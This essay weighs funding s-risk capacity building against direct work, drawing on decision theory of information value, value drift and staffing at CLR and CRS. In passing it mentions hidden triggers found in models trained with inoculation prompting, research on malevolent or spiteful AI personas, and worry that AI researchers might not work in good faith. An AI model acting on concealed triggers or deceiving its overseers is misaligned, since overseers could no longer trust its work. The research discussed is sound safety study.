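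The commenter who expected AI to outperform top experts around 2028 guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems at research. Someone replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work in under a year, so the problem is mainly with younger recruits such as high school students. Others thought this mattered less for policy and communications. But much s-risk work is research, so the possibility is more worrying for this field than for AI safety as a whole.

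The same progress could make other stored capacity more valuable. A donor who saved money may be able to hire thousands of AI systems to do research, without having to find and train each one. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) makes a similar case for unfinished research. Human researchers can hand a question they have clarified to AI systems, even if they are decades from answering it themselves. Without that guidance, the AI systems would have to judge what is worth studying. Commenters objected that AI companies may keep most of the computing power for their own priorities, and that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. One commenter thought short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful.

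In its plan for 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hoped to use human-level AI research assistants to make substantial progress on its own agendas. It expected companies to build excellent AI research engineers but to neglect assistants for conceptual and strategic work. CLR chose to study personas instead, and its review of 2025 doesn't list AI research assistants among its agendas, although its benchmark for research on safe Pareto improvements is a step toward them.

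Strategy research takes judgement about what to study and which conclusions to trust, and AI gains in ordinary knowledge work are only weak evidence of that judgement. In the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one commenter thought AI agents might for a time be very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, so companies would want human experts to supervise them. Another would trust AI researchers less than human ones with work that is hard to judge, because the AIs might not act in good faith.

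Work on s-risk strategy is very hard to judge because no experiment can settle its main questions. An AI assistant could write persuasive plans, and no one at CLR might be able to tell which would backfire. AI's judgement may improve quickly, but CLR needs assistants to become good at strategy while there is still time to act on their findings. Clear questions and some saved money would help CLR use that period well, however short it is.

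### Acting early under a deadline

Capacity builders reply that a deadline also makes mistakes more serious. The hidden triggers left by inoculation prompting were discovered while companies could still change their methods, but a similar flaw in the last system humans can correct would be permanent.

This affects the arithmetic, which counted a unit spent now as a gain of 1. Suppose the unit has a 60% chance of achieving +1 and a 40% chance of achieving −1, so that it is worth 0.2 on average. If research will reveal which interventions are good, a saved unit could reliably achieve +3, and waiting is better whenever the chance of using the unit in time exceeds 0.2/3, or about 7%. But if research only triples the size of the effect, without making it any clearer whether the effect will be good or bad, the saved unit is worth 0.6 on average and the threshold returns to one third. People who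 agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore still disagree about waiting, because they disagree about whether research will reveal which interventions are good.

Direct work also builds skill, so the choice between it and capacity building is less stark than the calculation suggests. Forethought notes that people working on problems that matter only if AI arrives soon form a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI arrives later. For someone unsure whether a project will help or harm, this favors direct work that is easy to stop and teaches the team something. CLR's tests of how current models reason about bargaining are a good example. CLR will have specific mistakes to report to AI companies if powerful AI comes within two years, and people who know how to run such tests if it takes fifteen.

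## Whether learning more leads to better decisions

Waiting beat acting under a deadline only if research would show donors which interventions to avoid. A general result in decision theory strongly favors learning as long as the person deciding can put exact probabilities on the outcomes, which people who are clueless about an intervention cannot do.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected utility of a rational agent with precise probabilities, and raises it if some possible result would change her choice. Expected utility is expected value, measured by whatever the agent cares about. Evidence is free in Good's sense if getting it doesn't change the agent's options or the value of any outcome. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of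 Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points to another forerunner in a 1931 article.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, lay out the proof as a table with a row for each possible act and a column for each possible piece of evidence. Each cell gives the expected utility of that act given that evidence. Someone who chooses without looking at the evidence has to pick one row and gets its average. Someone who looks first can pick the best cell in whichever column comes up. She can't do worse on average, because she could still pick the row she would have chosen without looking.

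Take an intervention that will turn out to be worth +10 or −10 with equal chances, while doing nothing is worth 0. A study can predict which it will be, and is right 70% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Acting without the study is worth 0 on average. Acting only on a favorable result is worth

0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 2,

so the study is worth 2 before costs.

The agent has to use the result sensibly, though. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the intervention is good. Acting at once is then worth 6, while acting only on a favorable result is worth 5, so she would do worse by following the study. A rational agent would act even after an unfavorable result, because she would still think the intervention 63% likely to be good. The study therefore neither helps nor harms her. A study this weak can change a rational agent's choice only if her initial probability lies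 between 0.3 and 0.7.

Good's assumptions matter a lot for research on s-risks. He assumes that information is free, but real studies take money and time, so even a useful study may not be worth doing. His argument also requires that whoever acts on the result shares the values of the person who wanted the study done, and that nobody else responds to the information in a way that makes things worse. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such responses can reduce welfare. Fire insurance is a standard illustration. Homeowners who don't know whose house will burn can insure one another, but if everybody learns this beforehand, the unlucky ones can't buy cover.

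In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without such presuppositions. They come fairly close to holding for a donor who privately reads a study before deciding where to give, but not for an institute that publishes its findings.

### When the odds are a range

Even the private donor may not be able to say that the odds are 50:50. Suppose the most she can say is that the chance of +10 lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Write *p* for that chance and *r* for how often the study is right. Acting only on a favorable result is then worth

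10 × (*p* + *r* − 1).

For a study that is right 70% of the time, this runs from −1 to +5. A favorable result raises the chance of +10, but only to somewhere between 0.37 and 0.90, so the donor still can't tell whether acting is better than doing nothing. More accurate studies do better:

| How often the study is right | Value of acting only on a favorable result | Chance of +10 after a favorable result |
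|---|---|---|
| 70% | −1 to +5 | 0.37 to 0.90 |
| 80% | 0 to +6 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| 90% | +1 to +7 | 0.69 to 0.97 |

Acting on the study beats inaction across the whole range only if the study is right more than 80% of the time. The required accuracy is 1 minus the lowest probability the donor takes seriously, so if her range started at 0.05, the study would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

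Studying first must also be better than acting at once, which is worth anything from −6 to +6. The difference in value is 10 × (*r* − *p*), which is positive across the range when *r* exceeds the highest value of *p*, also 0.8 here. A 90% study is therefore better than both alternatives on every weighing, even under the strict maximality rule. The woman in DiGiovanni's case had no such reason to stop and think, because the careful action that followed was too weak to make up for the gamble she gave up. Someone can be clueless about an intervention without being clueless about whether to study it, depending on how good the study is.

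If two independent 70% studies both come out favorable, the lowest chance of +10 rises to 0.58, and the policy of acting only when both are favorable is worth between 0.26 and 3.74. The second study therefore turns an unclear policy into a good one for the donor with a range of probabilities, though it adds nothing for someone who starts at exactly even odds, for whom one study and two are both worth 2. These figures assume that the studies' errors are independent, which is doubtful in a field of fewer than 50 people, many of whom have read the same essays.

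If the donor can afford only one weak study, she can still adopt the rule of doing nothing unless every weighing favors acting. With the 70% study she will never act, because neither result settles whether she should. Even an unfavorable result leaves the chance of +10 between 0.10 and 0.63. Compared with doing nothing from the start, she loses only the cost of the study.

Iskandar (2026) proves a more general result in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*. For an agent who ranks each plan by its lowest expected value, information is never worth less than zero if she may ignore it, but it can be if she has to act on it. In the example, a donor who had promised to follow the 70% study would have exchanged a guaranteed 0 for a possible −1. Organisations face this risk in practice, because one that has spent two years on a study may find it awkward to announce that the result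 should change nothing.

The value of the research can itself be a range. Among rational agents with exact probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the 70% study is worth 2 to one in the middle and 0 to one at either end, so someone who checked only the extremes would wrongly conclude that it was worthless. In Iskandar's example about managing the side effects of chemotherapy, removing all uncertainty was worth about £329 per patient on the reference assumptions, but from £84 to £514 across the assumptions he considered admissible. Which treatment was better also depended on the assumptions. A single figure for the value of s-risk research would probably leave out a much wider range.

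### Evidence that widens the range

So far the donor has known how reliable the study is, but for research on the far future she usually won't. Suppose the study could be right anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time. The chance of +10 is then between 0.14 and 0.97 after a favorable result, and between 0.03 and 0.86 after an unfavorable one. Both ranges are wider than the 0.2 to 0.8 she started with, so she knows before reading the study that it will leave her less certain.

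Statisticians call this dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as an inference becoming strictly less precise whatever one learns, and warns that whether it happens depends on the updating rule. The figures above use the usual rule, which updates each combination of probability and reliability separately. They also depend on a fairly extreme doubt, that the study might be less accurate than a coin toss. If its accuracy were between 50% and 90%, a favorable result would raise the top of the range and leave the bottom unchanged.

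DiGiovanni's view of bias could raise that doubt. If we can't say which way our biases distort the considerations we think of, a favorable verdict might reflect the enthusiasm of the people who reached it. But the study would be worse than a coin flip only if the bias were so strong that their approval counted as evidence against the intervention. That may be true of some advocacy, though it is a lot to assume about careful research by people who are looking for ways the intervention could backfire.

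Dilation has led to a debate about whether a rational person should ever pay to stay ignorant. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 2008 that people with imprecise probabilities may in effect do so. In Bradley and Steele's example, 10 black and 10 white marbles are split in some unknown way between two urns, with 10 marbles in each. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from. You can bet that the marble will be black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong.

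Before you know which urn it is, the chance of black is exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. Then someone offers to tell you which urn it is. If you learn it is urn X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might hold all of the black marbles or none. The same is true of urn Y, so either way the bet is now worth somewhere between −1 and 3. An agent who always picks the option with the best worst case will refuse the bet and end up with 0. If she foresees this, she will pay anything less than 1 not to be told.

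She would pay because she expects her later self to act on what she hears, even though she could ignore it. Decision theorists usually assume that people choose afresh at each step and know in advance that they will. If she could bind herself to bet whichever urn came up, the bet would still be worth exactly 1 and she would have no reason to pay. Iskandar's agent likewise never pays, because she chooses a complete plan before the evidence arrives and one available plan is to ignore it. A research group can get some of this protection by writing down, before it starts, what it would do in response to each possible finding.

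Maximality, a more permissive rule, still allows people to pay to avoid learning. Bradley and Steele show this by imagining a committee whose members hold different probabilities. One member, Mrs. Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X. If she alone decided what to do next, she would want to learn which urn it is, so that she could bet if it is X and decline if it is Y. But the committee may overrule her, so learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her, depending on what the committee does later. Paying a small fee not to learn is worth slightly less than 1. Neither option is clearly better, so maximality allows both.

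They then prove that under this rule an agent is always permitted to learn free evidence, though she is sometimes also permitted to pay to avoid it. They think no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better, and conclude that paying to avoid evidence is tolerable as long as it is never required. This helps the case for capacity building only a little, because DiGiovanni says that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer research, which can be true even if learning is always permissible.

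Ignoring evidence is also plainly sensible in some cases. Grünwald and Halpern give an example in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014). An agent knows the probability of an event, then observes something whose connection to the event is completely unknown. If she updates in the usual way, she no longer has any idea of the probability and, to guard against the worst case, guesses at random. If she knew beforehand that the event had a 90% chance, she would be right 90% of the time by ignoring the observation, but only half the time after updating on it. A donor who reads a brilliant essay about alien civilisations and can't say how it bears on her choice may likewise do better to leave her estimate unchanged.

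### Learning as a goal useful to almost any agent

During the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (17 to 23 August 2026), which discussed selected replies to DiGiovanni, one participant found it implausible that people could be clueless about whether learning more helps. The objection draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would still want many of the same means, such as survival, resources and knowledge. On this view, a chess player, a doctor and a paperclip maximiser all benefit from knowing more, so it would be surprising if an impartial altruist did not.

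The participant then argued more precisely that if there are strategies whose effects we are clueless about now but could learn to assess, it would be odd if we never had a reason to do so. Learning competes with other activities, such as resting when tired, but people in many fields find a sensible mix, and nobody has explained why altruists can't. The participant conceded that this was much less obvious than it had first seemed, because of dilation and because gaining real knowledge always requires giving something up.

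This is a useful challenge to DiGiovanni, but the comparison with other agents leaves out a difference in what their goals cover. A doctor who learns more about a disease can count the patients who recover. Her learning may also have side effects on distant galaxies, but these don't bear on whether it helps her, because her goals don't cover them. An altruist who cares about every sentient being has to count those effects. So does a paperclip maximiser that wants as many paperclips as possible across the whole universe, and the participant acknowledged that it too might be clueless. Convergence is therefore good reason to think that knowledge helps agents whose goals are local enough for feedback, but weaker reason to think it helps agents with cosmic goals.

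An essay on the EA Forum distinguishes exploration from intervention. An intervention requires knowing what a good outcome looks like, whereas exploration requires only that we recognise our ignorance and create conditions for reducing it. Its examples of exploration include controlled experiments on AI systems and infrastructure for early warnings. The distinction fits the worked example, where the study has some value even though the intervention has none on average. Exploration is less useful for avoiding side effects, since experiments on AI can produce techniques that companies then use, as the work on inoculation prompting did.

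London and Mohseni defend learning about one's own values, which Good's theorem doesn't cover. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. "Divide the orange" turns out to include several options, one of which is better for both. London and Mohseni prove that under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's values like this has strictly positive expected utility.

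The reasoning resembles Good's. Suppose an option looks worth 5, and reflection might split it into two versions worth 8 and 2. The average is still 5, but you can now choose the version worth 8. The proof assumes that your present valuation equals the average valuation you expect to have after reflection. That requires a definite expectation about thoughts you haven't had yet, which DiGiovanni denies we can justify. The proof also assumes that you can choose between the finer options. The arborist can hand over the rind, but a donor who realises that "humans settle space" covers both gentle and monstrous civilisations still can't choose the gentle ones. Ethical research of the kind the Center for Reducing Suffering does should therefore help most with decisions its readers control, such as which beings to count and which projects to fund.

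### What a falling rate of reversals would show

DiGiovanni treats past reversals as evidence that more are coming. If so, a long period without reversals should count as evidence the other way. One of the competition's selected entrants turned this into a formula. Let *v* be a person's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let *R* be the total squared movement she expects in that estimate if she keeps thinking indefinitely. Then

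chance that the sign will flip ≤ *R* / (*R* + *v*²).

Tomasik's blood donor, Andrew, ended with a total of +4. If he expects further thought to change the total by about 2, then *R* is 4 and the chance of a reversal is at most 4/20, or 20%. If he expects it to change by about 10, the limit is 100/116, or 86%, which is almost useless to him.

The formula assumes that a person can't predict which way she will revise her estimate. That is reasonable for someone with a single best guess, since if she expected to become more optimistic, she should already be more optimistic. To estimate *R* from experience, the entrant adds that people tend to think of the most important considerations first, at least as judged by their current beliefs. If so, the updates should shrink over time, and eventually it becomes safe to stop looking for more considerations.

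Similarly, chess programs such as Stockfish search for longer when their preferred move keeps changing. In the entrant's example, the preferred move changed at the 16th round of search and again at the 18th, then stayed the same through the 20th, and the engine played it. Someone asked what would happen if the player couldn't see the opponent's pieces. The entrant answered that the inequality would still hold, but conceded that the analogy would be weaker if the engine's stopping rule worked only because programmers had tuned it precisely.

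That seems to me the right place to press.

Programmers can use a chess engine's wins, losses and draws to learn how much stability is enough, but nobody gets this kind of feedback about the far future. Andrew's list also doesn't show the expected pattern, since his largest consideration came fifth out of six.

The entrant also acknowledges that the formula covers little. It limits the chance that more thinking will change a person's mind given the facts she has, but not the chance that those facts are poor, and the entrant accepts that a best guess about the long-run future may be quite bad. Much of the uncertainty about s-risks comes from poor facts. For example, reflecting on present evidence won't reveal how superintelligent systems bargain with one another. A falling rate of reversals would therefore be a good reason to stop deliberating and start looking for new evidence, but a much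 weaker reason to act.

### The record in s-risk research

How often have people in this field changed their minds? There doesn't seem to be a public log, but a few cases have dates.

- Tomasik changed his mind about seat belts between 2005 and 2013.
- Between 2008 and 2013 he also came to think more highly of ordinary academic research.
- In the first half of 2025, a participant in the Forum discussion took up the problem of cluelessness and read DiGiovanni's essays. They now work on animal welfare and think they would otherwise have been much likelier to work on AI safety, probably with a focus on s-risks.
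- Inoculation prompting looked effective in October 2025, and by April 2026 researchers had found its hidden triggers.

These are different kinds of change. The seat-belt case is the closest to a reversal of sign, and Tomasik needed no new facts for it, since he already knew that people eat chickens. The inoculation case came from an experiment, which fits the entrant's impression that the most convincing reversals come from facts nobody had at the time. But the experiment lowered confidence in a method without showing that the method did more harm than good. The other two cases are changes in priorities.

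None of the four cases involves s-risk researchers firmly recommending an intervention and later finding that it increased s-risks. This is more likely because CLR and CRS have made few firm recommendations in public that they could reverse than because their judgments are stable. The record therefore provides too little evidence to support either DiGiovanni's pessimism about this particular field or the confidence that his critics hope for.

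Researchers could, with little effort, keep a better record of how often learning more reverses their judgments. Once a year, they could write down whether they think each intervention they study is good or bad on balance, how sure they are, and what would change their minds. The record would take a while to become informative. If ten independent reviews produced no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as 26% per review at the 95% confidence level. After fifty reviews without a reversal, the limit would be about 6%. Researchers would also have to record how many hours they spent looking for objections, since reversals become rarer when people stop looking for objections.

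## Whether capacity stays with the aim it was built for

Knowing which interventions would backfire is useful only while the people who hold the money, skills and contacts still want to prevent suffering. Some will take other jobs, some will change their minds, and the rest will eventually have to hand over to someone else.

### Absorption and misdirection

Absorption happens when capacity built for one aim is used for a different but harmless one. Suppose a donor pays to train an s-risk researcher, who then spends her career improving weather forecasts. The donation has achieved nothing by the donor's own standards, but it has done no harm. Misdirection happens when someone uses the capacity against the original aim. If the researcher had studied how AIs might threaten one another, and then helped a company build an AI that makes more effective threats, the donor would regret the donation.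 This possibility isn't far-fetched, since some people who worried about dangerous AI went on to found companies that build it.

Absorption lowers the value of capacity towards zero, while misdirection can make it negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit of capacity is worth +2 when people use it as intended and −6 when they misdirect it. (The harm could well exceed the intended good, because it is easier to speed up one dangerous project than to slow them all down.) If *m* is the chance of misdirection, the unit is worth

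2 × (1 − *m*) − 6 × *m* = 2 − 8*m*,

which is positive only if *m* is below 25%.

Absorption makes this limit stricter. If *a* is the chance that a harmless agenda takes up the capacity, which is then worth nothing, the bet pays only if

*m* < (1 − *a*) / 4.

With a 60% chance of absorption, the limit on the chance of misdirection falls to 10%. A group could therefore tolerate a 15% chance of misdirection if it keeps nearly all its people, but not if it loses most of them.

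It's often hard to tell absorption from misdirection. A former s-risk researcher who moves into mainstream AI safety may help humans stay in control of the future, and a donor who can't tell whether human control reduces suffering can't call that harmless. Suppose the donor thinks absorbed capacity could be worth anything from −1 to +1. With 60% absorption and 5% misdirection, each unit of capacity is then worth between −0.2 and +1.0, so he no longer knows whether to build it, because his trainees may end up working on other people's agendas that could do good or harm.

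### What a wiser majority would do

Tomasik wants to make future generations as a whole wiser, a form of capacity building that doesn't rely on people who put suffering first. This works well for a donor whose values most wise people would share. It is riskier for negative utilitarians, who prioritize reducing suffering over everything else. Tomasik expects their values to differ sharply from the majority's, probably indefinitely. He asks whether making people wiser is bad by negative utilitarian standards if most of them would still spread life, and suffering with it, through the cosmos.

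He thinks a wiser future is probably good for negative utilitarians on average, though he allows that it may not be. One reason is that more sophisticated people may empathise with the negative utilitarian, seeing a brain much like their own that happens to find suffering very bad, and may come to care somewhat more about suffering themselves. The other is that even people who keep their moral views should recognise the advantages of compromise and make concessions to minorities. He compares this with democracy, which he thinks is generally better for all its members, in expectation, than rule by a randomly chosen dictator.

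Suppose 1% of people put suffering first. A random dictatorship gives them a 1% chance of getting everything they want, whereas a democracy in which the other 99% always outvote them gives them nothing. Tomasik's argument for democracy therefore holds only if the majority makes concessions worth more to them than that 1% chance. The majority would have to give up little if the worst suffering is easy to prevent. People who want to settle other planets could ban the torture of artificial minds and still get almost everything they want. They might be less willing to leave wild animals behind, since many people value nature for its own sake.

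Wisdom could also make space settlement more likely, by helping civilisation survive and cooperate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humans settle space, and that this would cause 10 units of suffering, so expected suffering is 5 units. If greater wisdom raises the chance to 80% and halves the suffering, expected suffering falls to 4. If it reduces the suffering only from 10 to 7, expected suffering rises to 5.6. On these invented figures, wisdom lowers expected suffering only if empathy and compromise remove more than 37.5% of the suffering that settlement would cause. Tomasik gives reasons to expect some reduction, but they don't show how large it would be.

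He has a partial answer. He thinks that, from a suffering-focused perspective, it would probably be better if humans never developed artificial general intelligence, but he expects them to develop it regardless, so he tries to push it in a more humane direction. If space settlement is similarly unavoidable, greater wisdom can't make it more likely, and any reduction in suffering is a gain. His case is much weaker if settlement is still in doubt, and he concedes that the case is more tenuous for people with unusual values.

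If "wisdom" must include concern for every sentient being, then spreading it means changing people's values, which is much harder than helping them reason well.

Compromise also needs two parties. A majority has no strategic reason to make concessions to a view that nobody holds any more, though it might still make some out of empathy. So even a negative utilitarian who trusts future people's wisdom has reason to want a group that keeps her priorities and has something to bargain with.

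### How many committed people leave

The evidence on whether such groups last comes mostly from effective altruism as a whole, and most of it is old. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, sorted people he knew by whether they put roughly half or roughly a tenth of their resources into doing good. About half of them had drifted over five years. Most had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. He found no single reason, but changes such as starting work, moving city, marrying or having children were a large factor for many.

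The more committed group had only 16 people, of whom seven drifted. Savoie later told readers that a quick look suggested about three quarters of the seven had moved to the less committed group, which would mean only about two had left altogether. Someone who only wanted the movement to survive might be fairly happy with that, but someone planning around full-time researchers would worry about all seven.

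Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that 20% of the 2,000 most engaged effective altruists would drop out over five years. *Retention in EA* compares this with other movements. It guesses that effective altruism retained people better than youth ministries in Southern Baptist megachurches and better than Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, but about as well as vegetarianism or slightly worse. These comparisons have very wide error bars, partly because the dropout rate depends on what counts as dropping out. Among the most engaged young churchgoers, 42% no longer reported high involvement, but only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement.

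Readers of the *EA Survey 2018 Series* raised another weakness of surveys at the time. People who have left a movement may be less likely to answer its surveys, so it is hard to tell whether someone who didn't reply has left or just skipped the survey.

If Todd's rate stayed constant, 41% of a group would remain after twenty years. At Savoie's rate of losing half every five years, 6% would remain. Both calculations probably exaggerate the losses, since someone who has stayed for ten years is less likely to leave than a newcomer. But a movement that wants to last for generations has to keep recruiting new people and persuading them of its aim.

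These figures also leave out the kind of loss most relevant to s-risks. Savoie defines value drift as becoming less motivated to do altruistic things and explicitly excludes changes of cause. By this definition, a researcher who gives up s-risks to work full-time on vaccines hasn't drifted. Unless people who work on s-risks are unusually loyal to altruism, their field should lose a larger share of its people than the movement does.

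### Two departures from CLR

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lost two leaders in 2025, for different reasons. Clifton (2025) announced in January, in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, that he was stepping down as executive director. For six years he had thought that reducing s-risks was the most important work in the world. Over the previous year or so, he had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether interventions against s-risks reduce or increase expected total suffering. The three other members of CLR's conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

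Clifton moved part-time to the funder Polaris Ventures to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare. He thought this work was more likely to be right by his own values, though he wasn't confident that it escaped the same problem. He still cared about suffering, so a donor who cares about suffering in general may think his skills continue to serve that aim, but one who cares specifically about s-risks lost an experienced leader. Even so, it is hard to call his departure a failure of the strategy, because it came from the kind of learning that capacity building is supposed to encourage.

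Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook had taken over from Clifton. Taylor became interim research director and had four months to explore other options before committing herself. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she would leave at the end of August for Forethought, where she expected to do more good by working on other longtermist priorities. In a footnote, she attributed her decision largely to ethical differences with CLR, since she does not hold suffering-focused views. She had spent three years at CLR, according to Forethought's *Mia Taylor* page, so CLR had trained and promoted somebody who did not share the ethical view behind its mission.

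That may still have been a good decision. CLR says it made substantial progress on the persona and readiness agendas under her leadership, and she intended to look for ways to contribute to s-risk reduction later. She and Clifton are now on CLR's board of trustees.

When people leave an organization, the work of replacing them can also shrink. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it lost staff in 2024 and 2025, and that it kept up essential community building but gave the rest lower priority. One purpose of its $400,000 appeal was to hire a community coordinator to reverse this.

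The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was growing again by the summer of 2026. It took eight summer fellows, up from four the year before, and hired the researcher Vili Kohonen. It had also hired Daniel Tan from the 2025 fellowship, but he had been on sabbatical since May to work with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an arrangement that might become permanent. CLR still needed more people to work on safe Pareto improvements, so it set up a four-week online course to find them.

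### Where the fellows went

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had 57 summer fellows between 2020 and 2025. Its *Team* page of November 2026 lists five of them (about 9%) among its staff and research affiliates. The five include the managing director, Cook, and the people who lead the conceptual and empirical research, DiGiovanni and Niels Warncke. Most of the researchers CLR hired over the last four years had been fellows.

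It's harder to say what became of the other 52. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* page follows seven past fellows to their next step:

- Macé, Tan and Warncke joined CLR. Warncke is still there, Tan is on sabbatical, and Macé no longer appears on the staff list.
- Lewis Hammond and Francis Rhys Ward went back to their doctorates, and Hammond also started part-time at the Cooperative AI Foundation.
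- Julia Karbing and Megan Kinniment-Williams received grants from the CLR Fund for independent study, which Karbing combined with community building.

CLR chose these examples to advertise the fellowship, so they are probably more favourable than average. They also describe what people did immediately after the fellowship, which may be a poor guide to their present work.

Nathaniel Sauerberg, a 2022 CLR fellow, was an outside mentor to one of the 2026 fellows on safe Pareto improvements. Sylvester Kollin, also a 2022 fellow, is first author on the bracketing paper, which gives clueless donors a reason to set the far future aside. That argument may be right, so this is hardly misdirection, but no s-risk donor would have planned it.

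It would also be unfair to count everyone outside CLR as absorbed. CLR has deliberately admitted experienced researchers who don't give s-risks much priority but whose interests overlap with its own. A fellow who now studies cooperation between AI systems at a university may be doing just what CLR hoped. Measuring absorption properly would require knowing what each fellow works on and why, and what they would have done without the fellowship.

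### CRS and its courses

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has an even shorter record. Its first online fellowship on s-risks began in September 2024 and required about two to four hours a week for six weeks. In *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship* (2024), CRS hoped that some graduates would be better placed to go on to CLR's programme, and it planned a second round for 2025. That round began in February 2026. In July 2026, CRS followed it with a course on suffering-focused ethics, which offered about 50 to 60 places (*Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics*, 2026).

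These courses could reach more people in a year than the number who work on s-risks worldwide, but a few hours of reading can't show how many will stay in the field. According to its review of 2024, CRS gave away 250 copies of Baumann's book on s-risks at one London conference. Giving away books costs little, but it may not change anyone's career. The review doesn't report what the first fellows did next.

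According to the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), it grew from three people to seven in late 2025, although many were part-time and together they made up about five full-time jobs. Its budget had been around $125,000 a year and would have to rise to at least $200,000. When a reader asked how seven people could live on so little, a co-founder said that he didn't need a regular salary and that pay was moderate in general.

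People who accept low pay are probably committed, which helps keep the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) on its mission. But low pay also makes CRS dependent on a few individuals and their savings. Although CRS plans over generations, its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sought money to get through the next year, and the first $100,000 of the $200,000 appeal was for keeping key staff.

### CLR's move towards mainstream AI safety

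The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has moved much closer to the rest of AI safety through its persona research, and a donor could reasonably see it as being absorbed into that field. In *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), CLR encouraged applications from people who knew little about s-risks but were interested in empirical AI safety. It expected to take at most one fellow for s-risk macrostrategy, the study of how to reduce s-risks without backfiring. Six of the eight fellows ended up working on personas. CLR's staff list in November 2026 had four empirical researchers and two conceptual ones. AI companies have their own commercial reasons to control what their models learn, and Anthropic worked on inoculation prompting at the same time as CLR. On this reading, people who donated to prevent s-risks are paying for safety research that others would have done anyway.

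The other reading is that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has influenced the mainstream. CLR planned for 2021 to investigate malevolence, including how advanced AI could come to prefer creating suffering. That was four years before the experiment on emergent misalignment, so it was not simply following a trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and others then built on the experiment. In 2025 CLR also studied whether training AI on games in which one player's gain is another's loss makes it spiteful, a question much closer to s-risks than to ordinary AI safety. In 2026 it decided to narrow the agenda to malevolent personas. An organisation drifting into general AI safety would more likely have broadened it.

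The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute supported the work on spite. Their support could mean that s-risk researchers persuaded funders with wider aims to pay for work they would otherwise have ignored, or that CLR chose questions such funders would like.

I think the evidence on the topic favours influence, because the interest in malevolence came first and CLR is now moving back towards it. The evidence on people is less reassuring. In the first half of 2026, CLR mentored 15 people on three projects, which dealt with how models generalise, selective learning and inoculation prompting. Someone could do excellent work on any of these without thinking about astronomical suffering. If CLR closed, its influence would last only if some of those people, or their colleagues at AI companies, kept asking what makes an AI cruel.

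### Safeguards

Restrictions on money are the easiest to enforce. The CLR Fund gives grants only for work to reduce s-risks. Savoie recommends donor-advised funds to people who fear they will become less generous. Money in these accounts is very hard to use for anything except registered charities, but a donor who loses interest in s-risks can still give it to a charity that works on something else.

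The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) puts tighter conditions on the people it supports through its *Research Affiliates Program* (2026). Affiliates choose their own questions, but their work has to aim at reducing s-risks. They report every quarter and get one-year contracts, which are renewed only if their research is good and useful enough. The programme started in June 2026 and had four affiliates by November, so no contract has yet run its full year. If an affiliate moves to another cause, the reviews can at best stop CLR from continuing to fund them, and they will still take their skills with them.

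Another safeguard is to select people for their values. CLR asks summer fellows for either alignment with its mission or a strong interest in one of its priority areas, so it can admit people who like the research but don't share the aim. It is stricter about macrostrategy, where it looks for a strong existing interest in reducing s-risks. This seems right, since those fellows help decide whether an intervention would backfire. A field of fewer than 50 people would struggle to apply the same test everywhere. Asking applicants about their commitment may not help much, since Savoie's acquaintances were confident before they drifted.

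Small cohorts let mentors get to know people well. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) later presented its small 2025 cohort as a deliberate choice, but its call for applications, *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025), gave limited mentorship capacity as the reason, so CLR may not have had much choice. Of the four fellows, Tan joined the staff and then went on sabbatical, and Matthew Hampton is now an affiliate. That retention rate is better than in earlier years, but it proves almost nothing with only four people and barely a year of follow-up.

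Governance has faced one real test, in January 2025, when CLR's executive director and whole conceptual research team doubted that anyone could tell whether work on s-risks helped. The board kept CLR on its mission, and Cook and Taylor, who took the doubts seriously, agreed that it should continue. The board did prevent drift, but whether that was good depends on whether Clifton was right, since a board can also keep an organisation from acting on a sound objection.

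A charity could try to avoid this with rules that commit it to reducing suffering but let the trustees abandon any programme that backfires. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) summarises CLR's charitable purposes as advancing education about emerging technologies, through research, grants, events and training, and pursuing any other charitable purposes the trustees choose. These come closer to fixing the means and leaving the end open, and the summary doesn't mention suffering. On that wording, CLR could become an ordinary AI safety charity without changing its purposes, and its commitment to s-risks depends mainly on who the trustees are. The six trustees include Clifton, Taylor and Baumann, who also works at CRS.

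## Whether research and movement growth can cause harm

CLR could add to suffering even if its trustees never lose interest in reducing it. A field can do damage without being misdirected, while everyone in it stays loyal to its purpose. Some people will read its warnings and find the danger attractive, and others will use its papers in ways the researchers never wanted.

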